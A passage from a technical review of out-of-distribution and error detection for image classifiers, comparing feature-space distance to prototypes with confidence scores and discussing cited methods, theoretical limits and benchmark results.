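Other researchers want encoders to discard even more. Late in training, the features of each class tend to draw closer to their average, which is called neural collapse. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) introduces training objectives meant to produce it. These improved accuracy on four benchmarks, and the resulting features transferred better to new tasks, with an average relative gain of 5.5%. Yang and colleagues consider neural collapse ideal for classification but catastrophic for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

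Neural collapse, however, happens to familiar inputs, while feature collapse happens to unfamiliar ones. Very compact classes could even make an unfamiliar input easier to spot, as long as the encoder doesn't pull it into one of them. Some evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' test of supervised contrastive learning, which draws examples of the same class together. With Mahalanobis distance, false alarms rose from 25.6% to 32.0% for images from other domains and from 70.1% to 80.8% for held-out classes. With nearest-neighbor distance, they rose from 35.0% to 44.4% for other domains but fell from 70.3% to 64.7% for held-out classes.

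## The case that distance in feature space answers the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that distance is the wrong measure for any encoder trained only to tell known classes apart, whereas advocates of better encoders assume it is the right one once the features are good enough. Distance to a prototype shows whether an input's features are unusual, but the operator wants to know whether the input comes from a different source than the training data. Measuring distance can therefore miss inputs from a new source that have ordinary features, and flag inputs from the training source that have unusual ones.

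They state the point formally with Bayes' rule. The probability that an input x is out-of-distribution depends on the ratio p(x|OOD)/p(x), where p(x) is how common such inputs are in the familiar data and p(x|OOD) is how common they are among unfamiliar inputs. Distance to the prototypes can at best estimate p(x). Suppose one familiar photograph in 1,000 has a certain odd pattern of features. The pattern is a strong warning if one unfamiliar photograph in ten has it, but it is evidence that the photograph is familiar if only one unfamiliar photograph in a million does.

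### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it images of dogs, whose features overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

This is a case of feature collapse. Limiting how much an encoder can shrink distances would only partly help, because it might keep a dog slightly apart from a cat but wouldn't make that difference larger than the differences among cats.

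An example with three classes is extreme, so Li and colleagues also estimated how much information more realistic networks lack. For each of four networks trained on ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They then tested it on new images from the same two sources. A real detector doesn't get to train on the unfamiliar images. If even the oracle can't separate the two groups, they conclude, the encoder has made them indistinguishable and no distance rule can tell them apart. They call one minus the oracle's AUROC the irreducible error.

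The oracle can only use a flat boundary, so it isn't a strict upper limit on performance. If unfamiliar inputs formed a ring around the familiar ones, no straight line would separate them, but distance from the center would separate them perfectly. Li and colleagues call the oracle a proxy for the best possible performance, and "irreducible" is best read as an estimate too.

The irreducible error shrinks slowly as models grow. Li and colleagues compared twelve encoders on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The largest, a version of DINOv2, still had an irreducible error of over 5%.

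### The useful directions depend on what turns up

The second failure occurs when the features contain the difference but irrelevant differences obscure it in the distance. To measure this, Li and colleagues gave Mahalanobis distance an unfair advantage. They found the main directions of variation in the familiar and unfamiliar images together, tried keeping the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, and used whichever number gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

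A developer can't choose the best directions in advance, because they differ from one kind of unfamiliar input to another. For one of the transformers, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it worse on textures and on the nature photographs of iNaturalist.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports a similar gap on some smaller benchmarks. It covers 24 pairings of familiar and unfamiliar datasets on four networks. A linear classifier trained on examples from both datasets had an AUROC of at least 0.94 on every pairing. Distance did worst with a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, where the linear classifier scored 0.953 and the better of Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor distance scored only 0.635. But the gap is often much smaller. On the 18 far-OOD pairings, the better of the two distances scored between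 0.75 and 1.00.

His explanation is that a detector fitted only to familiar data can measure how far away an input is but can't determine which direction matters. Scaling each direction by its spread, as the Mahalanobis distance does, can even make detection worse. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in each of 100 others, and unfamiliar inputs differ by 15 units in the first. Among familiar inputs, the squared Euclidean distance has a standard deviation of about 142 and the squared Mahalanobis distance about 14. The difference adds 225 to the first and only 2.25 to the second, so the unfamiliar inputs stand out by 1.6 standard deviations with the Euclidean distance and by less than 0.2 with the Mahalanobis distance.

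Relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to discount irrelevant directions using only familiar data. In Li and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, it performed little or no better than plain Mahalanobis distance. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) reports improvements in most settings, with the largest for encoders that were pre-trained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet. How much the method helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the encoder, as it did in Ren and colleagues' original experiments.

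### Better models of familiar data, worse detection

A more accurate model of the familiar data doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to a ResNet-50's ImageNet features, which is the model behind Mahalanobis distance. They then gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions alike. As they did, the model fitted familiar images worse, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose steadily. The example with 100 uninformative directions shows how this can happen. But this result comes from one network, and across Müller and Hein's 44 models, Mahalanobis distance did better on average than nearest-neighbor distance, which ignores spread.

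Li and colleagues also give an example with a single feature. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow Gaussians with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A model centered at 0 describes the familiar data perfectly, and ranking inputs by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of about 0.855. A model centered far below 0 describes the familiar data badly, but distance from its center ranks inputs by their value, which gives a higher AUROC of about 0.921.

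The bad model scores higher only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie on the right. If their mean were −2, its AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the accurate model would still score 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where unfamiliar inputs will lie has good reason to prefer the accurate model. The example shows that distance is rarely the best detector for a particular kind of unfamiliar input, but it doesn't provide a better one for someone who doesn't know where those inputs will lie.

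What counts as unfamiliar also depends on the purpose. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and half show cats, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of how common each breed is would rate every dog as far more unusual than every cat. That rating is useless for spotting animals that are neither. Similarity to the nearest prototype avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on how common a class is.

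### Which claim the dogs refute

People who treat low similarity as a reason to distrust an answer often also claim that high similarity is a reason to trust it. The dogs are a counterexample to that second claim, because they were close to the cat images and every answer available to the network was wrong.

The first claim still holds because it concerns only inputs with low similarity. The two claims also differ logically. An encoder always gives identical inputs identical features, so different features must come from different inputs, but different inputs can also produce the same features.

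Irrelevant features are a more serious problem for the first claim, because they can move a familiar input far from its prototype. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar images and 100 dogs, and its threshold rejects 5% of the familiar ones. If distance doesn't separate the two groups, the threshold also rejects about 5% of the dogs. Of the roughly 55 rejected images, 50 are familiar. Low similarity would then be almost no evidence of where an image came from.

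Defenders can reply that they never needed to know where an image came from. If the classifier decides only by comparing images with its prototypes, its answers for all 55 images still lack support. This is a fair reply to the objection that distance answers the wrong question, but the check accepts 95 of the dogs, so it gives very little protection to an operator who is worried about them.

### Training on more kinds of images

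The dog experiment failed because the network had seen only three classes. An encoder pre-trained on many kinds of images has probably learned to distinguish dogs from cats, whatever classes its user cares about. Li and colleagues accept that extensive pre-training generally improves detection but deny that it removes the underlying problem.

Later results are better than their argument might suggest. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) used DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, without further training. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new image to the average of all the familiar images, which serves as a single prototype for the whole dataset and requires no class labels. The table gives AUROCs for three near-OOD tests. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of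 ImageNet, and SSB-hard contains images from classes that closely resemble ImageNet's.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 vs. SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 vs. NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.864 | 0.714 | 0.700 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.923 | 0.795 | 0.800 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.970 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Encoder size clearly matters. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Prototypical Outlier Proxy* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-200, and the network's top softmax probability scored 0.799 on SSB-hard and 0.859 on NINCO. Only the largest DINOv3 encoder did better. Barkley and colleagues didn't train an oracle, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors come from missing information or from a poor choice of distance.

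Leaving the encoder unchanged seems to matter. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that an unmodified DINOv2 with nearest-neighbor distance was a strong detector, and that fine-tuning it on ImageNet made results worse on three of four unfamiliar datasets. Yang and colleagues saw a similar loss on images from other domains.

This reply assumes that pre-training covered the distinctions that will matter later. Li and colleagues compared 54 models on ImageNet-OOD and found that performance jumped for those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the ImageNet-OOD images come. The encoders of those models had already been trained on classes that were new to the classifier. A deployed bird classifier would benefit in the same way, since a web-scale collection probably includes most of the animals it will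 be shown. There is less reason to expect the benefit for a new disease or a manufacturing defect that no one has photographed.

### Prototypes for the unknown

A different reply is to supply the missing term in the ratio, p(x|OOD), by giving the classifier information about unfamiliar inputs. The obvious way is to add an "unseen" class and train it on examples. Li and colleagues trained a network with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the unseen examples. This worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

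Outlier exposure keeps the same classes but trains the network to give them all equal probabilities whenever it receives an image from an outside collection. When Li and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, detection improved on most datasets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits. But accuracy fell by over 10% on images of known classes that looked different (covariate shift), such as blurred or noisy photographs and photographs from other collections. This is a serious drawback in any setting where covariate shift is common and the classifier would otherwise have labeled the images correctly.

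Prototypes for the unknown don't necessarily require outside images. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prototype-based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, concede that comparison with known prototypes alone is inadequate when unfamiliar inputs lie close to the familiar data. They therefore create artificial outliers by extrapolating from it. Gong and colleagues' method, Prototypical Outlier Proxy (POP), places the extra prototypes before training begins:

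1. Arrange the known classes in a tree of categories, so that a deer is closer to a horse than to a ship. Fix each class's prototype so that its cosine similarity to another is 1/(h + 1), where h is the height of the lowest category containing both.
2. Add a few outlier prototypes that are less similar to every class than any two classes are to each other. On CIFAR-10, the least similar classes have h = 3 and a similarity of 0.25. The best results came from two outlier prototypes at h = 4, which gives a similarity of 0.2.
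3. Train the encoder with the outlier prototypes as additional wrong answers. No training image belongs to them, so training pushes every image's features away from them.
4. Score a new input by its highest class score times the length of its feature vector.

POP's average FPR95 was 16.5% on CIFAR-10, 47.8% on CIFAR-100 and 37.3% on ImageNet-200, compared with 24.2%, 54.1% and 42.7% for the best competing methods. Removing only the outlier prototypes raised POP's CIFAR-100 figure to 53.3%, so they contributed much of the gain.

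POP's advantage mostly disappears on the hardest tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, POP accepted 66.9% of the unfamiliar images, compared with 59.1% for an ordinary network's top softmax probability. On SSB-hard, the figures were 66.7% and 65.8%. POP did much better than the softmax when CIFAR-10 was familiar and CIFAR-100 unfamiliar, accepting 32.2% of the unfamiliar images against 59.9%.

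The method assumes that the category tree is a good guide to where unfamiliar inputs will fall. When Gong and colleagues replaced the tree with random prototypes, the average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose to 63.1%. The outlier prototypes also occupy only the regions between known classes. They probably would not have helped with the dogs, because a prototype placed between cats and trucks does not train the encoder to separate dogs from cats.

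### Learning the unknown from test inputs

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DynProto*, build prototypes of the unknown from the unlabeled inputs that arrive while the classifier is in use. They noticed that unfamiliar images assigned to the same known class tend to resemble one another. If some of them are easy to detect, those can help expose the others. The method works as follows:

1. Average the training features of each class to get the known prototypes.
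2. For each class, keep a store of up to 30 recent test inputs that the model assigned to that class with a suspiciously low score. At first, the score is an ordinary one such as the top softmax probability.
3. Group the inputs in each store into clusters and average each cluster to get a prototype of the unknown.
4. Compare each new input with both kinds of prototype. Its score is A/(A + 5B), where A adds up its exponentiated similarities to the known prototypes and B does the same for the unknown ones.

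The score resembles the ratio that Li and colleagues ask for, because it compares two explanations of the input. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, its average FPR95 over six unfamiliar datasets was 28.5%, compared with 37.5% for the next-best method. On SSB-hard, its FPR95 was 49.5%, compared with 64.0% for the best competing method and 84.5% for the top softmax probability. All the methods used the same encoder, so it must have contained a good deal of information about these images that the other scores did not use. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis of the second failure and suggests that developers can partly repair it.

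DynProto depends on a steady supply of unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues varied the proportion of unfamiliar inputs and compared DynProto with NegLabel, which uses a fixed list of words for things outside the known classes. They used ImageNet as the familiar data, textures as the unfamiliar data, and CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, as the encoder.

| Familiar inputs per unfamiliar one | DynProto FPR95 | NegLabel FPR95 |
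|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 42.1% |
| 50 | 15.9% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 29.2% | 43.8% |
| 500 | 67.0% | 44.4% |

Adding some images of pure noise to the stream lowered the last DynProto figure to 39.0%. Even so, the method is weakest when unfamiliar inputs are rare, as they normally are in many applications. It also can't help with the first input of an unfamiliar kind, and it needs some members of each kind to look suspicious from the start. If every dog had the features of an ordinary cat, none would enter the store except by accident.

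### When detection is possible at all

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved that no method that sees only familiar examples, however many it sees, can learn to detect unfamiliar ones for every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. Some errors are unavoidable when the two kinds of data overlap, and the researchers also proved impossibility results for cases without any overlap.

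Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the second result. Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never coincide, an unfamiliar one may lie arbitrarily close to a training example. A rule that guards against this must reject nearly every input outside the training set, including most familiar ones. If one input in ten is unfamiliar, their bound implies that no rule can guarantee an error rate below 9% in all such cases, while accepting every input gives an error rate of 10%.

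The outlook is much better if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every possible familiar one. The rule "accept an input if it lies within τ of some training example" then never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer and fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. This rule is a threshold on nearest-neighbor distance, with every training example as a prototype. If the familiar data also have a known maximum width, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without a fixed gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as long as the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar data changes smoothly enough.

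The dogs violate the gap condition in feature space, where they lie among the cats. In pixel space a gap may well exist, since no photograph of a dog is also a photograph of a cat, but using it can require an astronomical number of examples. A few dozen circles of radius τ cover a square ten times as wide as the gap. In 100 dimensions, covering a cube of the same width takes more than 10¹⁰⁰ balls of that radius, and even a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. An encoder makes the task feasible by discarding most of the variation between images, but a distance threshold can work only if the encoder preserves the gap.

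## The case for detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

People who rely on a classifier mostly want to know whether its answer is wrong. Whether the input is familiar is an imperfect clue, because a classifier can label an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. Proponents of detecting errors would therefore judge any warning signal, including low similarity to the prototypes, by how many wrong answers it flags and how many correct ones it flags by mistake.

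*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and says monitors should reject everything else. It argues that out-of-distribution detection is a substitute for this task, and that researchers don't need one because they can count the errors on labeled test sets.

They also argue that "out-of-distribution" has no clear boundary when the classes stay the same. As they brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. Any line between familiar and unfamiliar photographs in this series is arbitrary, but each of the network's answers is right or wrong, at least while a person can still tell what the photograph shows. They accept that photographs from new classes are a special case, because the network's answer is always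 wrong.

### A perfect detector that misses 45 errors

Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 inputs of three kinds.

| Kind of input | Number | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 45 |
| Known classes in new conditions | 60 | 12 |
| New classes | 40 | 40 |

If the model answers all 1,000 inputs, it makes 97 errors, a rate of 9.7%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs rejects the 100 in the last two rows. This removes 52 errors and 48 right answers, leaving 45 errors among 900 answers, or 5%. The detector's AUROC is 1 for identifying unfamiliar inputs but only 0.74 for separating wrong answers from right ones, counting ties as half. A perfect detector of errors would reject 97 inputs and leave no errors.

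Most of the benefit comes from rejecting the 40 inputs from new classes. Rejecting only those would cut the error rate to 57 in 960, or 5.9%, without losing a right answer. Also rejecting the other 60 would lower the rate by less than one more percentage point and discard 48 right answers.

Rejecting the 60 inputs may still be worthwhile. With the losses used earlier, 10 for a wrong answer and 1 for a rejection, answering them has a total loss of 120 and rejecting them a loss of 60. If a wrong answer is only three times as bad as a rejection, answering is better, with a loss of 36.

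### Counting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared warning signals from four research fields that had mostly tested their methods separately. They pointed out that researchers usually justify OOD detection as a way to catch a classifier's failures, but then measure how well a detector separates two datasets. This test rewards the detector for accepting a familiar image even when the classifier gets it wrong.

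They proposed using the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. This is the error rate among answered inputs, averaged over all possible thresholds, so lower is better. A method also scores better if it makes the classifier itself more accurate. The table gives their results for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-100 images.

| Test images | Top softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
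|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Known classes, new subclasses | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Known classes, damaged by blur, noise and so on | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

Distance did better on two of the three tests with new classes and worse on all the other tests. The pattern was similar on the other datasets, and no method tested beat the softmax baselines across the full range of tests.

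They also found that rounding had hurt the softmax's performance. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, many top probabilities round to exactly 1, so they can't be ranked against each other. For the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones from 0.859 to 0.949. Earlier comparisons with transformers may therefore have made the softmax look worse than it was.

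### SENA and the use of known mistakes

Monitors that aim to catch errors can still use distance to stored examples. Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues built one in *SENA* (2023), which learns from the network's mistakes on its own training images as well as from its successes:

1. For each class, collect the features of its training images, and separate the images that the network labels correctly from those it gets wrong.
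2. Estimate how densely the correct examples are packed, and keep the 10% in the densest regions as representatives.
3. Measure the distances among the representatives, and the distances from the representatives to the misclassified examples. Where the two ranges overlap, take the mean of the distances plus one standard deviation. This is the class's threshold.
4. For a new input, compute the average distance to the representatives of the predicted class. Reject the prediction if it exceeds the threshold.

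Suppose the representatives of "cat" lie 1 to 6 units from one another and 4 to 12 units from the misclassified cats. The ranges overlap between 4 and 6. If the distances in that overlap have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, SENA rejects a "cat" prediction when the average distance exceeds 5.6.

Ferreira and colleagues counted an alarm as correct only if the network's answer was wrong. They scored the alarms with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the alarms match the errors perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The table averages their results over 16 experiments with new classes and 16 with altered images of known classes. Outside-the-Box, an earlier monitor, records the ranges that each class's features take in training and rejects inputs outside them.

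| Monitor | New classes | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| SENA | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Outside-the-Box | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Energy score | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Top softmax probability | 0.44 | 0.31 |

SENA clearly beat the softmax, but this doesn't show that learning from mistakes helps, because Outside-the-Box did at least as well without it. The test also put the softmax at a disadvantage, because Ferreira and colleagues chose its threshold using the training images, on which a network is rarely wrong and probably more confident than on other images. In the experiments with new classes, most errors came from those classes, so a good detector of unfamiliar inputs would have scored well too.

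The altered images better test the difference between the two aims. On these images, both SENA and Outside-the-Box rejected many correct answers, the same fault that Ferreira and colleagues find with OOD detectors. A distance still responds to harmless changes in the image, even when the goal is to detect errors.

### Why one score may not be enough

In the earlier example with prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 0), the ambiguous input at (1, 0) has a best similarity of 0.61. A similarity threshold high enough to reject it would also reject an input at (−1.2, 0), which has a best similarity of 0.49 but clearly belongs to A, with a probability of 0.99. A probability threshold alone would accept the unfamiliar input at (−6, 0). If the model answers only when the best similarity is above 0.1 and the top probability is above 0.8, it rejects (1, 0) and (−6, 0) and accepts (−1.2, 0). This rule combines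 distance rejection and ambiguity rejection, which Dubuisson and Masson distinguished in 1993.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, worked out the best possible rule by extending Chow's analysis to an incomplete list of classes. They assume that an OOD input belongs to none of the known classes, so any answer to it is wrong. The best rule computes

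s(x) = r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x)

and rejects the input if s(x) is greater than ε₁. The terms are:

- r(x), the expected loss from answering x if it is familiar;
- g(x) = p(x|OOD)/p(x), how much more common x is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones;
- π, the share of inputs that are OOD;
- ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃, the losses from rejecting a familiar input, answering an OOD input and rejecting an OOD input.

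The formula follows from comparing the expected losses of answering and rejecting. The critics of feature-space distance say that a distance can't measure the ratio in the formula's second term.

Suppose the losses are again 10 and 1, and π is 0.04, as in the 1,000-input example if we count known classes in new conditions as in-distribution. The score is then 10 times the chance of error plus 0.375 times g, and the model rejects any input that scores above 1. For an input with a 5% chance of error, the first term is 0.5. If that input is equally common among in-distribution and OOD inputs, its score is 0.875 and the model answers. If it is four times as common among OOD inputs, its score is 2 and the model rejects it. An input with a 12% chance of error scores at least 1.2, so the model rejects it however familiar it is. If there are no OOD inputs, the second term disappears, which leaves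 Chow's rule.

Developers often can't put numbers on the losses, so Franc and colleagues also considered one version of the problem with limits on how many familiar and OOD inputs the model accepts, and another with limits on precision and recall. In each version, the best score is r(x) + μg(x), with a different constant μ.

Their synthetic example has three classes centered at −1, 1 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1. The OOD inputs are also centered at 3, with a standard deviation of about 0.45, so they would look more typical than most members of the third class if judged by distance to the nearest class average. The model had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD ones. A threshold on r alone couldn't meet these limits. A threshold on g alone met them with an error rate of 15.7% among the accepted familiar inputs, and the best combination of r and g lowered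 this to 13.3%. Both had an AUROC of 0.88, so AUROC didn't reflect the improvement.

The gains on real images are much smaller, partly because nobody knows the true r and g. Franc and colleagues used the top softmax probability as a proxy for r and nearest-neighbor distance as a proxy for g. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data and 80% of familiar images accepted, the error rates among accepted familiar images were 0.676% for probability alone, 0.665% for distance alone and 0.652% for the combination. The combination made about one fewer error than distance alone per 8,000 accepted familiar images.

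Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that, without assumptions about the data, no method can learn the best rule from familiar data alone. This extends an impossibility result by Fang and colleagues. The method in *SCOD* also uses unlabeled inputs recorded while the classifier is in use. It trains a second classifier to distinguish these inputs from the training data and estimates g from that classifier's output. This presumably works only if the recorded inputs include enough of the unfamiliar inputs that matter.

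### Judging both tasks together

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score for how familiar the input is and another for how likely the classifier's answer is to be right. Each score has its own threshold, and the classifier answers only if both scores meet their thresholds. The paper also proposes two metrics for such "double scoring" (DS) systems, DS-F1 and DS-AURC.

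DS-F1 is the highest F1 score that any pair of thresholds achieves. F1 is twice the number of correct answers, divided by the sum of the number of inputs answered and the number of in-distribution inputs. In the 1,000-input example, with 960 inputs from known classes, answering everything gives 1,806/1,960, or 0.921. The perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs gives 1,710/1,860, or 0.919, which is slightly worse than using no detector. The perfect detector of errors gives 0.969.

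However, F1 penalizes errors too lightly for many uses. Answering one more in-distribution input with a probability p of being right adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 if p is more than half its current value. At an F1 of 0.92, any answer with more than a 46% chance of being right raises F1 on average. If a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and declining to answer has a loss of 1, the threshold is 90%.

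DS-AURC is closer to what a cautious operator needs. For each share of in-distribution inputs answered, it takes the lowest error rate any pair of thresholds achieves, then averages these rates. Every OOD input that the classifier answers counts as an error. The table compares single scores, measured by ordinary AURC, with pairs of scores, measured by DS-AURC, on the OpenOOD benchmark, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a vision transformer for ImageNet.

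| Score or scores | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 20.3% | 36.8% | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 34.0% | 46.5% | 25.2% | 9.9% |
| Nearest neighbors | 22.1% | 34.7% | 26.1% | 10.3% |
| Top probability and Mahalanobis | 20.2% | 35.5% | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| Top probability and nearest neighbors | 19.7% | 33.5% | 22.9% | 7.9% |

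Rates in different columns aren't comparable, because they depend on how many unfamiliar images each test set contains. Within a column, a pair can't do worse than either of its scores, apart from small numerical effects, because the metric uses the thresholds that work best on the test set and one threshold can always be set to accept everything. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative. Adding Mahalanobis distance to the top probability cut the error rate by about a fifth on ImageNet's far-OOD images, but by only 6% on its near-OOD images and hardly at all on CIFAR-100's.

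In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, then tested them on handwritten digits. They combined the top probability with ReAct, which limits unusually large features before computing the class scores. The F1 was 0.244 with the top probability alone, 0.249 with ReAct alone and 0.260 with both. The best thresholds for the digits would have raised the F1 with ReAct alone to 0.303, a larger gain than adding the second score gave.

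On CIFAR-100's near-OOD images, better training helped more than adding a second score. The researchers' training recipe, SURE+, uses stronger image augmentation and averages the network's weights over the course of training, among other changes. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7% and, with top probability as the only score, lowered the error rate from 20.2% to 17.3%. Part of the improvement comes from the classifier making fewer errors, which a detector added after training can't achieve.

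### Ships in radar images

Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tested how well distance detects both new classes and ordinary errors, using the same six pre-trained encoders for both. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each to recognize cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. The images came from two satellite collections, FUSARShip (about 1.5-meter resolution) and OpenSARShip (about 20-meter resolution).

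The distance to the nearest class average was compared with two confidence scores, the top softmax probability and dropout variance. Dropout variance measures how much the probabilities vary when the model classifies each image ten times, with a random part of the small classifier switched off each time.

They tested the scores on unknown classes by leaving one type of ship out of training at a time. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the missing type.

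| Collection and unknown class | Distance to class average | Softmax confidence | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, tankers | 0.879 | 0.425 | 0.502 |
| FUSARShip, fishing vessels | 0.663 | 0.421 | 0.490 |
| FUSARShip, cargo ships | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.517 |
| OpenSARShip, fishing vessels | 0.829 | 0.750 | 0.520 |
| OpenSARShip, cargo ships | 0.579 | 0.458 | 0.498 |
| OpenSARShip, tankers | 0.480 | 0.584 | 0.515 |

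Distance beat softmax confidence in four of the six cases, by a wide margin for the FUSARShip tankers. But each figure comes from whichever encoder did best with that score, so a developer who had to choose an encoder in advance should expect worse results. Dropout variance performed close to chance throughout. Awais and colleagues attribute this to the encoder being fixed, which means the random changes affect only the small classifier.

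Distance did little to catch mistakes among the three known classes. When the training and test images came from the same collection, its AUROC for detecting errors ranged from 0.42 to 0.57, depending on the encoder and the collection. The researchers conclude that distance responds mainly to shifts in the features rather than to ambiguity between classes.

Results varied more when models trained on one collection were tested on the other, with AUROCs between 0.35 and 0.76. One model trained on OpenSARShip labeled almost every FUSARShip image as a cargo ship. It was right 64.5% of the time because most of the ships were cargo ships, but it recognized none of the tankers and almost none of the fishing vessels. Its distance score had an AUROC of 0.45 for detecting these errors, slightly worse than guessing. When a whole collection looks different from the training images, most images may be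 far from every prototype, and distance is then little help in identifying wrong answers.

Awais and colleagues report only distance and dropout variance for these tests of ordinary errors. Their results therefore show that distance missed the errors, but not that softmax confidence would have caught them.

### The errors that confidence misses

Those who favor distance scores can reply that confidence scores are most likely to miss errors on new classes. When tankers were left out of training on FUSARShip, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.425, which means the model tended to be more confident on the unknown tankers than on the known ships. Developers can use a labeled test set to find mistakes on known classes and adjust the confidence threshold to catch them, but they can't do this for a class that no one has thought to collect.

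This reply is consistent with the results above. Jaeger and colleagues found distance most useful on new classes, SENA beat the softmax by a wider margin on new classes than on altered images, and Guérin and colleagues agree that every answer about a new class is wrong. The reply supports using distance alongside confidence, as Franc and colleagues recommend with their formula, but gives no reason to use distance alone. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), including Guérin and two of his 2022 co-authors, also treat the two as complementary. Their framework has separate monitors for conditions outside the system's intended use, for inputs unlike the training data and for signs that the model is failing. They try it out on finding the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

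Distance deserves more weight when new classes are more common. In the numerical example, 4% of inputs were OOD, and the model rejected an input with a 5% chance of error if it was more than 1.33 times as common among OOD inputs as among familiar ones. If only 4 inputs in 10,000 were OOD, it would have to be about 140 times as common. Few detectors provide evidence that strong for near-OOD inputs, so an operator who rarely meets new classes would do better to focus on ordinary mistakes, unless an error on a new class is exceptionally harmful.

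Defenders of distance can also reply that an operator can't tell how accurate a classifier is on known classes in new conditions. We know that the classifier in the 1,000-input example gets 48 of 60 such inputs right only because that figure is given. An operator has no labels, so accuracy could be 80%, as after the first step of brightening the photographs, or 38%, as after the third. Refusing to answer until someone has checked a sample is reasonable if errors have serious consequences, even if many of the withheld answers turn out to be right.

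## Whether low similarity measures epistemic uncertainty

Having a person label the withheld inputs helps a classifier mainly when its uncertainty about them comes from missing knowledge, which the new labels can supply. Low similarity seems to identify these inputs, because training data that don't resemble an input contain little information about it. On this reading, distance from every stored case directly measures epistemic uncertainty.

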